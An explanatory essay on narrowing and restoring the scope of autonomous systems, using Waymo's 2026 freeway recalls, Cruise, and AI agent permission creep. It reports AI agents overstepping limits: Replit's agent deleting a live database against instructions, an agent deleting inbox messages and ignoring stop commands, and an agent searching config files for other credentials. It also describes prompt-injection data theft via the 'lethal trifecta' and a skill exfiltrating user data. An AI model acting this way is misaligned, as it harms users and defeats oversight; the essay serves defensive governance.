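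Attackers don't send requests at random, so for security the relevant number of trials is the number of attacks. If testers try to trick the agent 60 times and fail every time, the upper bound on the success rate is 5% per attempt. At that rate, a thief who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

### When experience is good evidence

Despite all this, people rely on experience with complex machines every day, often rightly. Aircraft are the best example. An airliner type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, but it can make tens of millions of flights in total. No test program could justify confidence in all those flights in advance.

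*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a way around this, using the example of a newly certified aircraft. The regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft of that type will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the larger record supports confidence in the following six months, when the fleet is larger. Salako and Muhammad note that Bishop and colleagues have since turned this idea into a formal method for staged deployment.

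Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the size of each step matters. After 10,000 edits without a failure, and with no other knowledge, the chance of completing the next 1,000 without one is 91%. The chance falls to 50% for the next 10,000 and 10% for the next 90,000. A company that expands by a small fraction of its existing record therefore takes a modest risk each time and keeps learning, but that record offers little support for multiplying its volume by ten.

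This argument depends on conditions that aircraft meet unusually well. Use has to stay stable, so that future flights resemble past ones. Failures have to be noticed, as air crashes are. There has to have been enough use to reveal the failures that matter. The harm from a failure also has to be limited, because even a very long clean record leaves some chance of failure.

Waymo's city driving meets these conditions fairly well. The cars drive similar streets every day, the company must report crashes, and the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles. A single crash can kill, but the fleet's record can be compared with that of human drivers, whose crashes can also kill. A new road type doesn't meet the first condition, and the fleet starts with almost no miles on it.

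Some office agents, such as one that sorts internal requests into folders, meet the conditions better than a robotaxi does. The requests vary little from month to month, and if one is misfiled, the person expecting it will soon ask where it is. A mistake might cost $10 of staff time. A reviewer who is paid $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each request costs 25 cents per request. Removing the reviewer therefore saves money if the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 40 requests, and 120 requests without a mistake are enough to establish that with 95% confidence.

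The retailer can do the same calculation for edits to email addresses. If an account takeover costs $2,000, dropping the reviewer saves money only if fewer than one in 8,000 of the agent's edits leads to a takeover. Showing that requires about 24,000 edits without a takeover, which the retailer would reach in seven weeks at 500 a day. But the calculation is only valid if the retailer would have noticed every takeover and if thieves had already been trying to take over accounts.

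## Narrowing the scope again: Waymo's freeway service, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's record on city streets couldn't show whether its cars were safe on freeways. The company opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 and has halted it twice since. Waymo chose to make the first halt, in May 2026. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too.

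### Sixteen entries into construction zones

Waymo described the first round in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. The next day, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. The filing doesn't give the extent of this restriction or the date it ended, but Waymo's cars were on Bay Area freeways on May 18.

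That day, seven of them drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo attributed the entries to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car could therefore detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid something the software ranked as a greater danger.

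The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On June 8, after asking for more data, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns all of them, so the recall consisted of a software update and changes to its operations. Waymo began the update on June 16 and finished it by June 29.

According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on June 25. Public freeway rides didn't return until late July, starting in Phoenix, so the June driving was probably without public riders. By November, Waymo also offered freeway rides in Austin, which wasn't among the four markets affected by the May pause.

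On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

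On November 11, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for public service and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite Waymo's corrections after May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

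Waymo said the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called the incursions "recurring". Each description has some support. The recall report and the DMV describe 16 entries on only four dates, but on three of those dates several cars made the same kind of mistake.

The restriction was still in force on November 18, when *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) described its terms. The DMV had set no date for deciding whether to lift it.

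### What earlier tests could have caught

Before the public launch, Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles and staged hazards on a closed course, such as an overturned car. Construction is far more common than an overturned car, so testing probably included many construction closures. But miles are a poor measure of how well testing covered these closures, because fifty cars with the same software passing the same closure in one night may amount to little more than one independent test.

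A better measure is the number of different closures the cars have handled, broken down by layout. If they handled 300 closures without entering a closed zone, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A fleet that met ten new closures a night would need a month to collect that evidence. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still enter a closed zone about once every ten days.

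The April events were also a warning. Waymo responded by improving its cars' awareness of closures and their response to them, but in May the cars failed differently, by driving between cones. After the first six entries, the company could have tested its cars on every common kind of freeway closure before loosening the restriction. If it did, the tests missed at least one important layout.

The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one. The recall report doesn't describe what Waymo tested the fix on, so outsiders can't tell how many closures the new software had handled or how many it got wrong.

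One part of the fix was software that improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That may not have helped at a traffic break on an open freeway.

Waymo also restored the service to nearly its full scope. In a July statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that freeway operations were resuming throughout the service area, "including areas with construction". The company could have kept driverless cars away from known closures for a few more months and sent cars with specialists through them instead. That wouldn't have helped with emergency closures, but it would have reduced the risk to road crews while Waymo checked the fix.

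It's hard to judge whether the fix partly worked. The known entries fell on three dates in the 27 weeks before the May halt and on one date in the 15 weeks after public rides returned. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement, and Waymo hasn't published the freeway miles for either period. The filing also refers to "other events" in the first period without describing them.

Waymo's response was slower the second time. In May, its committee restricted freeway driving the day after the entries. In November, the nationwide halt came six days after the Route 101 entries, on the same day as the DMV's order. The delay could be a sign that Waymo's standard is slipping, but one slow response isn't enough to establish that.

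### Why the city streets stayed open

The known failures happened on freeways, where the cars travel fast and road crews may have only cones for protection. Waymo can also easily enforce a limit based on road type, since it can route its cars around every freeway. The main drawback for riders is longer trips.

Much the same software drives on freeways and city streets, and city streets also have cones and police cars, so the boundary between the two is less clear than it looks. At 25 mph, though, a car that misreads a closure has more time to stop and does less damage if it doesn't. Waymo's good record on city streets also includes whatever construction zones its cars met there. The lower speed and the record make a reasonable case for continuing service on city streets, but they don't show that the software handles cones well.

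Waymo has no separate freeway comparison showing that its cars are safer there than human drivers. If they are, each trip that moves back to a human driver adds some risk, and Waymo's supporters could argue that the freeway ban is too strict. Nobody was hurt, and nearly 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, most of them with human drivers at the wheel. But thousands of cars share a software fault, which makes it different from one distracted driver, especially after the company has tried to fix it.

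Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, would go much further and require an expanding robotaxi service to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Taken literally, this standard would block nearly every expansion for years. Showing even a tenfold lower death rate would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death, or 13 years at Waymo's June 2026 pace. A requirement to handle particular hazards, such as closures, is much easier to test.

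### How a regulator or a company cuts back

The California DMV can in principle use a permit restriction to cut back any part of a company's domain, including areas, road types and hours. It can also order a company to reduce its fleet. Under the state's new rules, Sierra Daily News reports, local emergency officials can temporarily declare an area off limits, and robotaxis must stay out or leave. A company whose cars do not comply with the order may face a permit restriction or suspension.

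The DMV's treatment of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the range of these measures. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, concluding that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as having lost both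 permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A narrower restriction would have been hard to design for Cruise. A car can need to pull over after a crash on any street at any hour, so there was no road type to exclude. A regulator that restricts only part of a service also relies on the company's data to establish which parts the fault affects, and the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise told it.

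Waymo narrowed its own domain after a flooding incident in 2026. On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo excluded more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads that day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. The smaller domain was an interim remedy, and in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one.

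This boundary was harder to draw than one around freeways, because flood risk changes with the weather. The interim limits were evidently not enough. About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

| Case | Who cut the service, and when | What they cut | What would restore it |
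|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | DMV, 22 days after the crash | All driverless service and testing in California | Proof that Cruise had corrected the problems |
| Waymo floods, April 2026 | Waymo, the same day | Times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads | A final remedy, then in development |
| Waymo freeways, May 2026 | Waymo, the next day | Freeway driving | Finding and addressing the root causes |
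| Waymo freeways, November 2026 | DMV, six days after the Route 101 entries | Driverless freeway service and testing in California | Evidence of a safe response to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations |

The DMV has announced no mileage or pass mark for restoring Waymo's freeway service. It can therefore base its decision on the actual fault, since 25,000 more miles of open freeway would prove little about how the cars handle cones. But without a published target, neither Waymo nor the public can tell how close the company is to restoring the service. The DMV could ask for results on a set number of different closures, including some that Waymo's engineers hadn't seen before the test.

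The ban also prevents Waymo from testing driverless cars on California freeways, so it has to gather the evidence from simulation, closed courses, drives with a specialist and any driverless testing in other states. That evidence is less direct, especially when a specialist takes over before the car reaches a road crew, but this is a reasonable tradeoff because the ban protects the workers.

### Taking permissions back from an agent

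The online retailer could remove its agent's permission to edit accounts in several ways:

1. It could restore approvals, so that each edit waits for a person. This is the mildest step, and it keeps the service running. It works only if the retailer still has staff with the time and knowledge to review edits.
2. It could remove the editing tool, leaving the agent able to read accounts. Someone should check that the agent can't make the same edit another way, such as through a web browser or a command line.
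3. It could revoke the credential that lets the agent write to the database. The database would then refuse the edits whatever the agent's settings said. If several agents share the credential, they would all lose access.

Revoking a credential doesn't always take effect immediately, because many systems issue temporary access tokens that may keep working until they expire. Tokens from Microsoft's login service usually last 60 to 90 minutes, although some applications can reject them sooner. An agent making an edit every minute could make dozens more in that time, so the retailer needs a way to block edits in the database itself. It should also cancel scheduled and unfinished tasks.

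None of these steps repairs the edits the agent has already made. The retailer would have to find them in its logs, check them and reverse the wrong ones, starting with changed email addresses. It would also have to change the agent's instructions, because an agent that has lost its editing tool but is still instructed to update addresses may tell a customer that it made a change when it didn't. A smaller envelope therefore needs a short test too, preferably before an emergency.

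An agent's scope is otherwise easier to narrow than a robotaxi service's, because no passenger is partway through a trip and staff can usually do the work by hand for a while. Noticing that something is wrong is harder than narrowing the scope. Passengers filmed Waymo's cars, highway patrol officers encountered one on the road, and state and federal regulators could question the company. Almost nobody sees a wrong email address, and no regulator routinely checks the retailer's agent.

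The retailer therefore has to look for failures itself. It could check a random sample of edits each week, and set an alert for any account that has a password reset and an order within a day of getting a new email address. It also needs someone with the authority to remove the permission immediately, without first persuading the team that wanted it. That person should already know which agents hold the permission, because in a company where any employee can build an agent, finding them all may take longer than switching them off.

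### Stop conditions to set before an expansion

A stop condition is a rule, written before an expansion, that specifies which events will narrow the envelope again and by how much. It should be set early because customers depend on the new service after launch, and every halt then has visible consequences. The conditions should include near misses. Waymo reported no collision in the Route 101 entries, so a rule triggered only by injuries wouldn't have stopped the service.

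For the retailer's agent, the rules might look like this:

| Event | Immediate step | Evidence for restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over an account through one of the agent's edits | Revoke the credential | The fix blocks that attack and variations of it on a copy of the database |
| Two wrong edits in a week have the same cause | Restore approvals for that kind of request | 300 varied requests of that kind with no wrong proposal |
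| More than three edits are wrong in a random sample of 300 | Restore approvals for all edits | A new sample that meets the original target |
| Logs are missing, or nobody has done the weekly check | Restore approvals for all edits | Complete logs and a finished check |
| A failure returns after a fix | Remove the editing tool | A review by someone outside the agent's team |

The last rule is the most relevant to Waymo's freeways. A second failure of the same kind is evidence about both the fix and the process that approved it. The company should then need stronger evidence than it did the first time, and someone who didn't approve the first fix should judge that evidence. California's DMV took on that role in November, while the retailer would have to appoint someone.

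Missing logs belong on the list because a company can't apply the other rules if it can't see failures. Without logs, the retailer would have no good reason to believe the agent was working perfectly, even if it was.

Strict rules also cause false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of the agent's edits are wrong, a rate the retailer has decided to accept. A random sample of 300 would contain more than three wrong edits about one week in fifteen, just by chance. Restoring approvals for a few days would then take around four hours of staff time a day. That is worthwhile when the alternative is letting thieves into customers' accounts, but not for an agent that only files messages.

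## Tracking how an agent's scope accumulates

The retailer can take back only the permissions it knows its agent has. A robotaxi company's territory appears on a public map, but an agent's scope may be spread across settings pages, saved approvals and other companies' software. It can also grow through many small changes, none of which prompts a review of the whole, a problem usually called scope creep.

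### Six ways an agent's scope grows

| Route | How it might happen at the retailer | Why nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" choices | An employee clicks "always allow" on a database command during a busy afternoon | One click also answers every later prompt of that kind |
| Inherited rights | The agent works through a manager's account, and the manager gains access to payroll | Nobody changed the agent |
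| Newly connected accounts | Someone connects a shared mailbox so the agent can look up old complaints | The reviewer considers the mailbox alone |
| Tools that change after approval | The maker of a shipping tool adds a function that redirects parcels | The retailer approved the tool months ago |
| Credentials that never expire | A database key made for a one-week cleanup still works a year later | An unused key causes no trouble until someone misuses it |
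| Pilots that become permanent | A Christmas trial ends without a decision, and the agent keeps its access | Ending the trial takes a decision, but continuing doesn't |

In each case, a permission lasts longer or covers more than the reason for it justifies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that the original permission may come to apply for longer or more widely without the user granting anything new.

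A saved approval can be much broader than the action that prompted it. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that approvals could carry over to later tasks and sessions. OpenCode saves an approval for one exact command, while Goose saves it for a whole tool. In tests on three of the agents, saved approvals raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

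Inherited rights are common among add-on tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,562 applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that a plugin can inherit broad rights over the computer it runs on, with little isolation. Network functions appeared in 1,438 of the applications and system functions in 1,237. Many tools need these functions, so the counts measure exposure and not misuse.

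An approved tool can also change without a new approval prompt. *ETDI* (2025) explains that standard MCP software typically didn't recheck a tool's full definition each time an agent used it. Its example is a wallpaper tool that keeps the same name and version number but later starts uploading the user's financial documents.

Most changes to tools are probably innocent, but they are frequent enough to matter. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official list of MCP tool servers for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. These changes to the listings may not match changes to the tools. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior directly by sending the same inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently even though the researchers had fixed the software version.

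An agent's permissions rarely shrink by themselves. *MCP-38* (2026) observes that permissions are added for new features but not removed when those features disappear. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them as circumstances change, let them expire, or audit whether they were still valid when the agent used them.

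### Auto-approve in Claude Code

The most detailed public data on how users widen an agent's scope comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its own coding agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models. It could follow whole Claude Code sessions and compare users by experience, but it could see only individual tool calls from the customers' agents. A model classified the conversations because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

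| Measure in Claude Code | Starting point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in January 2026 |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The longest 0.1% of turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

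People may have come to trust the agent without ever testing it. Auto-approve use grew gradually, and no user had to collect evidence before switching it on. Among customers' agents, people had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic favors another reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, intervening when necessary. This is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, because programmers can test code and usually undo a bad edit. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

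The rise in interruptions supports this second reading less than it seems to. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason is mainly about stopping a dangerous action. Users also can't interrupt an action that takes less than a second.

The figures may also exaggerate how much any one person changes. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group is mostly people who liked it. Some of them may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find it, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

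Watching and stepping in therefore makes sense for code that someone will test before it goes live, but less so for the retailer's agent, because a thief can use a changed email address before an employee notices the edit.

### What people approve when asked

Turning on auto-approve removes less protection if users were already approving nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

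A careful reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a normal prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

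The testers worked in a practice environment, so they risked less than people working on their own files. But that doesn't explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts by setting broad rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command for a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule has nearly the same effect as the first, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of sessions started with permission checks turned off.

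In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. This was a large change to how much the agent could do without asking, but the company tested it first, unlike a user who clicks "don't ask again". Auto mode ignores the broadest of users' old rules, and a second AI system checks actions that the remaining rules don't already allow. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The ignored rules stay in the settings file, so they take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

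### What a review of single changes misses

Suppose an agent has twelve tools, and someone has carefully reviewed each one. The number of pairs is:

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

No one has reviewed any of those pairs or the 220 possible groups of three. A thirteenth tool would add 12 pairs and 66 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but a team that reviews one tool at a time has no way to find the harmful ones.

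The best-known dangerous combination is the "lethal trifecta", which the software developer Simon Willison described in June 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that a stranger could have written
- a way to send information out

Suppose a retailer's agent can look up accounts and read customers' messages, and the team then lets it open web pages to check delivery times. The new permission also lets the agent send information out, though it looks like permission only to read, because a request for a web page can carry information in the address. A stranger's message could instruct the agent to look up someone's account and open an address that contains the details. Each permission has an ordinary purpose, and the person approving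 the last one may not know about the other two.

A single tool can also have all three features. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of MCP servers offered at least one tool that an attacker could use in this kind of theft. Nearly every category of server included tools with all three features.

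Checking each action as it happens can also miss how an agent's scope accumulates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes sequences in which the agent has permission for every call, but the combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to allow.

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 4% if the ten attempts at each scenario count as one. The attacks had also been tuned to beat an earlier model. Commenting separately on auto mode, Willison accepted that it was better than constant approval prompts but still worried more about planted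 instructions than about accidents. The retailer would be unwise to combine all three features just because its current model passed such a test.

Risk can also build up without any single dangerous combination. Suppose each change to an agent raises its expected loss, meaning the chance of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, by 15%. After ten changes the total is:

1.15^10 ≈ 4.05

An agent's expected loss would then rise from $1,000 a month to about $4,000. If the retailer's rule required a full review only when a change added more than 20%, none of the ten changes would trigger one.

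The increases multiply when changes affect different parts of the risk. One change might give the agent more requests, another might make mistakes more likely, and a third might make each mistake more expensive. If each change instead added 15% of the original loss, the total would be 2.5 times the original. Few companies can estimate such percentages precisely, but the total grows a good deal whether the increases multiply or add.

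### Measuring access that an agent doesn't need

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure excess access. At each step of a task, they count the permissions the agent has but doesn't need for that step, then add up the counts:

exposure = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and Pₜ is the set it needs at that step. In the paper's simplest example, the agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

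| How the agent gets its permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each only for its own step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many products use the second method, asking for permission at the first use and then remembering the answer. This avoids granting access too early, but leaves as much access in place after the agent has finished with it as the first method does. In twelve simulated tasks, the average exposure was 26 for the first method, 13 for the second and zero for the third. The researchers designed the tasks, so these numbers illustrate the difference but don't estimate its size in real offices.

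*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 real "skills", the packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. It counted an action as excessive if the action went beyond the user's request or if the task worked just as well without it. Nearly 10% of the skills (6,590) took at least one such action. One skill that was supposed to track the user's work sessions and draw a chart also collected the computer's network settings and command history and had the agent send them to an outside account.

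That count covers only what the skills did in tests. It excludes permissions that a skill had but never used, so the share of skills with more access than they needed could be higher. It is also approximate, because the detection tool made some errors on 200 skills that people had checked by hand.

### When earlier access decided the harm

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The model made the mistake, but it could destroy live data only because the agent had earlier been given write access to production systems. The same command would have done very little damage on a copy of the database. Replit later announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

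*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. It could do this because it already had the access needed to delete her messages, and her instruction didn't change that access.

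Old access can also help an attacker. In a 2026 case involving Meta's assistant, Muse, Zhang and colleagues report that abilities users had given the assistant remained available through its account token, a stored credential. An attacker with access to a user's computer could later have used that one token to use all of them, even though each permission may have been sensible when the user gave it.

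### Listing what an agent can really do

To control an agent's total scope, a company first needs to list the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do by any route. For each permission, the retailer could record who granted it and why, when the agent last used it, and when it expires. It could also mark whether the permission exposes private data, lets in text from strangers, or sends information out. Anyone could then spot an agent with all three, the lethal trifecta, without testing 220 groups of tools.

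An inventory of an agent's access has to go beyond the settings page and include any keys the agent can read, saved approvals, and rights it inherits from users. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. If it had found one, it could have gained access that nobody had knowingly given it.

Current products make an agent's permissions harder to track than they should be. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control. A company may have to piece together its inventory of permissions from several systems. It needs the inventory to know which permissions to remove, though the inventory doesn't prevent harm by itself.

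### Letting permissions expire

An expiry date ends a permission unless someone renews it. The key for the retailer's one-week cleanup could expire after eight days, and the Christmas trial's access could end on January 15.

Yu and colleagues tested permissions that expire after each step, using a small model in a simulated mailbox. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where its permission to send lasted, and in none of the three where the permission expired after each step. It completed its real task every time. But the test covered only one task, and the researchers knew in advance which permission each step needed.

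Software would have to work that out. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible, because an agent's task arrives as text, and software can calculate from that text which permissions the task needs. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence from real skills. When they restricted excessive actions to tasks that called for them, such actions fell by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task they tested.

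Expiry also creates renewal requests, which people may approve without thinking. Yan found a related problem with permission rules that users set in advance. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

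This group's rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved many of the unwanted actions when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

In Yan's study, people who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, a much better result than that of the testers in Anthropic's study. This is probably because more than a third of the actions they saw were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw only one unwanted action among many harmless prompts. Renewal requests will mostly be harmless too, so a company should keep them few. It could let unused permissions lapse without asking anyone, and send requests to renew the rest to a named owner with a record of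 how the agent has used each permission.

A permission should also lapse when the tool behind it changes. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of listings with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. He recommends rechecking a description as soon as it changes and periodically checking the whole list. Checking descriptions won't catch every change in behavior, so Chen and colleagues compare a tool's responses with a saved record. In one test of 16 tasks, this reduced the number affected by altered tools from 15 to 9, which makes it useful as an extra check but not sufficient on its own.

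### Budgeting for change and reviewing the whole

A cumulative-change budget limits how much an agent's scope may grow between full reviews. The retailer might allow a 50% rise in expected loss. Two changes that each raise it by 15% would compound to 32%. A third such change would bring the total to 52%, so it would have to wait for a full review.

The company should measure growth from the last full review, not the last change, much as California's speed rule for robotaxis measures from the approved permit. If percentages are too hard to estimate, the retailer could use points instead. For example, it could assign one point for a new data source, three for write access and four for removing a person's approval, and do a full review when the total reaches six.

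Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a stricter approach in which the system would fix a ceiling on the agent's effects when a user first grants access. The agent could earn more freedom below the ceiling by producing evidence, but no evidence it produced could raise the ceiling. This would stop small steps from adding up without limit, though a user could still set the ceiling too high. Neither the ceiling nor the budget has a track record in ordinary offices yet.

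A periodic review can find permissions that are not counted in the budget, such as those the agent gained when a manager changed jobs. The reviewer should go through the agent's complete list of permissions and ask which ones the company would grant today. The team should then test the agent with all its remaining tools, including against simulated attacks that combine several of them.

People may judge a whole better than its parts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people think harder about one large decision than about many small ones, but it doesn't measure safety, because many of those rejections were probably about taste or technical approach.

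If a full review takes three hours, a company with 40 agents would need 120 hours for each round. It could set a three-month schedule for agents that have the lethal trifecta or can make permanent changes, and a yearly schedule for those that only sort messages. An agent should move to the three-month schedule as soon as it gains a permission that puts it in the riskier group.

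## Checking whether the safety standard itself has slipped

A review of everything an agent may do depends on the standard the reviewer applies, and that standard can slip. Suppose the retailer has promised to restore approvals if more than three edits in a weekly sample of 300 are wrong. One week the sample contains four wrong edits, and somebody suggests that one was only a formatting mistake, or that the limit was too strict. Either could be true, but if the retailer keeps excusing results this way, it may end up accepting twice as many mistakes as it meant to.

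An organization can come to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied this process at NASA, named it the normalization of deviance.

### The shuttle's damaged seals

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On January 28, 1986, after a freezing night, one of these seals failed on Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

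Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. In Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the damage goes through roughly three stages:

1. It was a surprise, because the design allowed for no erosion at all.
2. Engineers explained it. They analyzed the damage, made a fix and concluded that the joint would still hold.
3. When damage appeared again and the shuttle still came home, NASA treated erosion within certain limits as an accepted risk.

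Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. In *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, Vaughan told Astronomy that problems and fixes followed one another until "accepting the failure was normal and routine".

Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she recalled discovering that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. For example, NASA's waivers were part of a formal procedure, although the presidential commission on the accident took them for reckless exceptions. An auditor who checked only whether managers had followed procedures might have found little wrong.

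The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by then anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was dangerous.

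### Feynman on flights that came back

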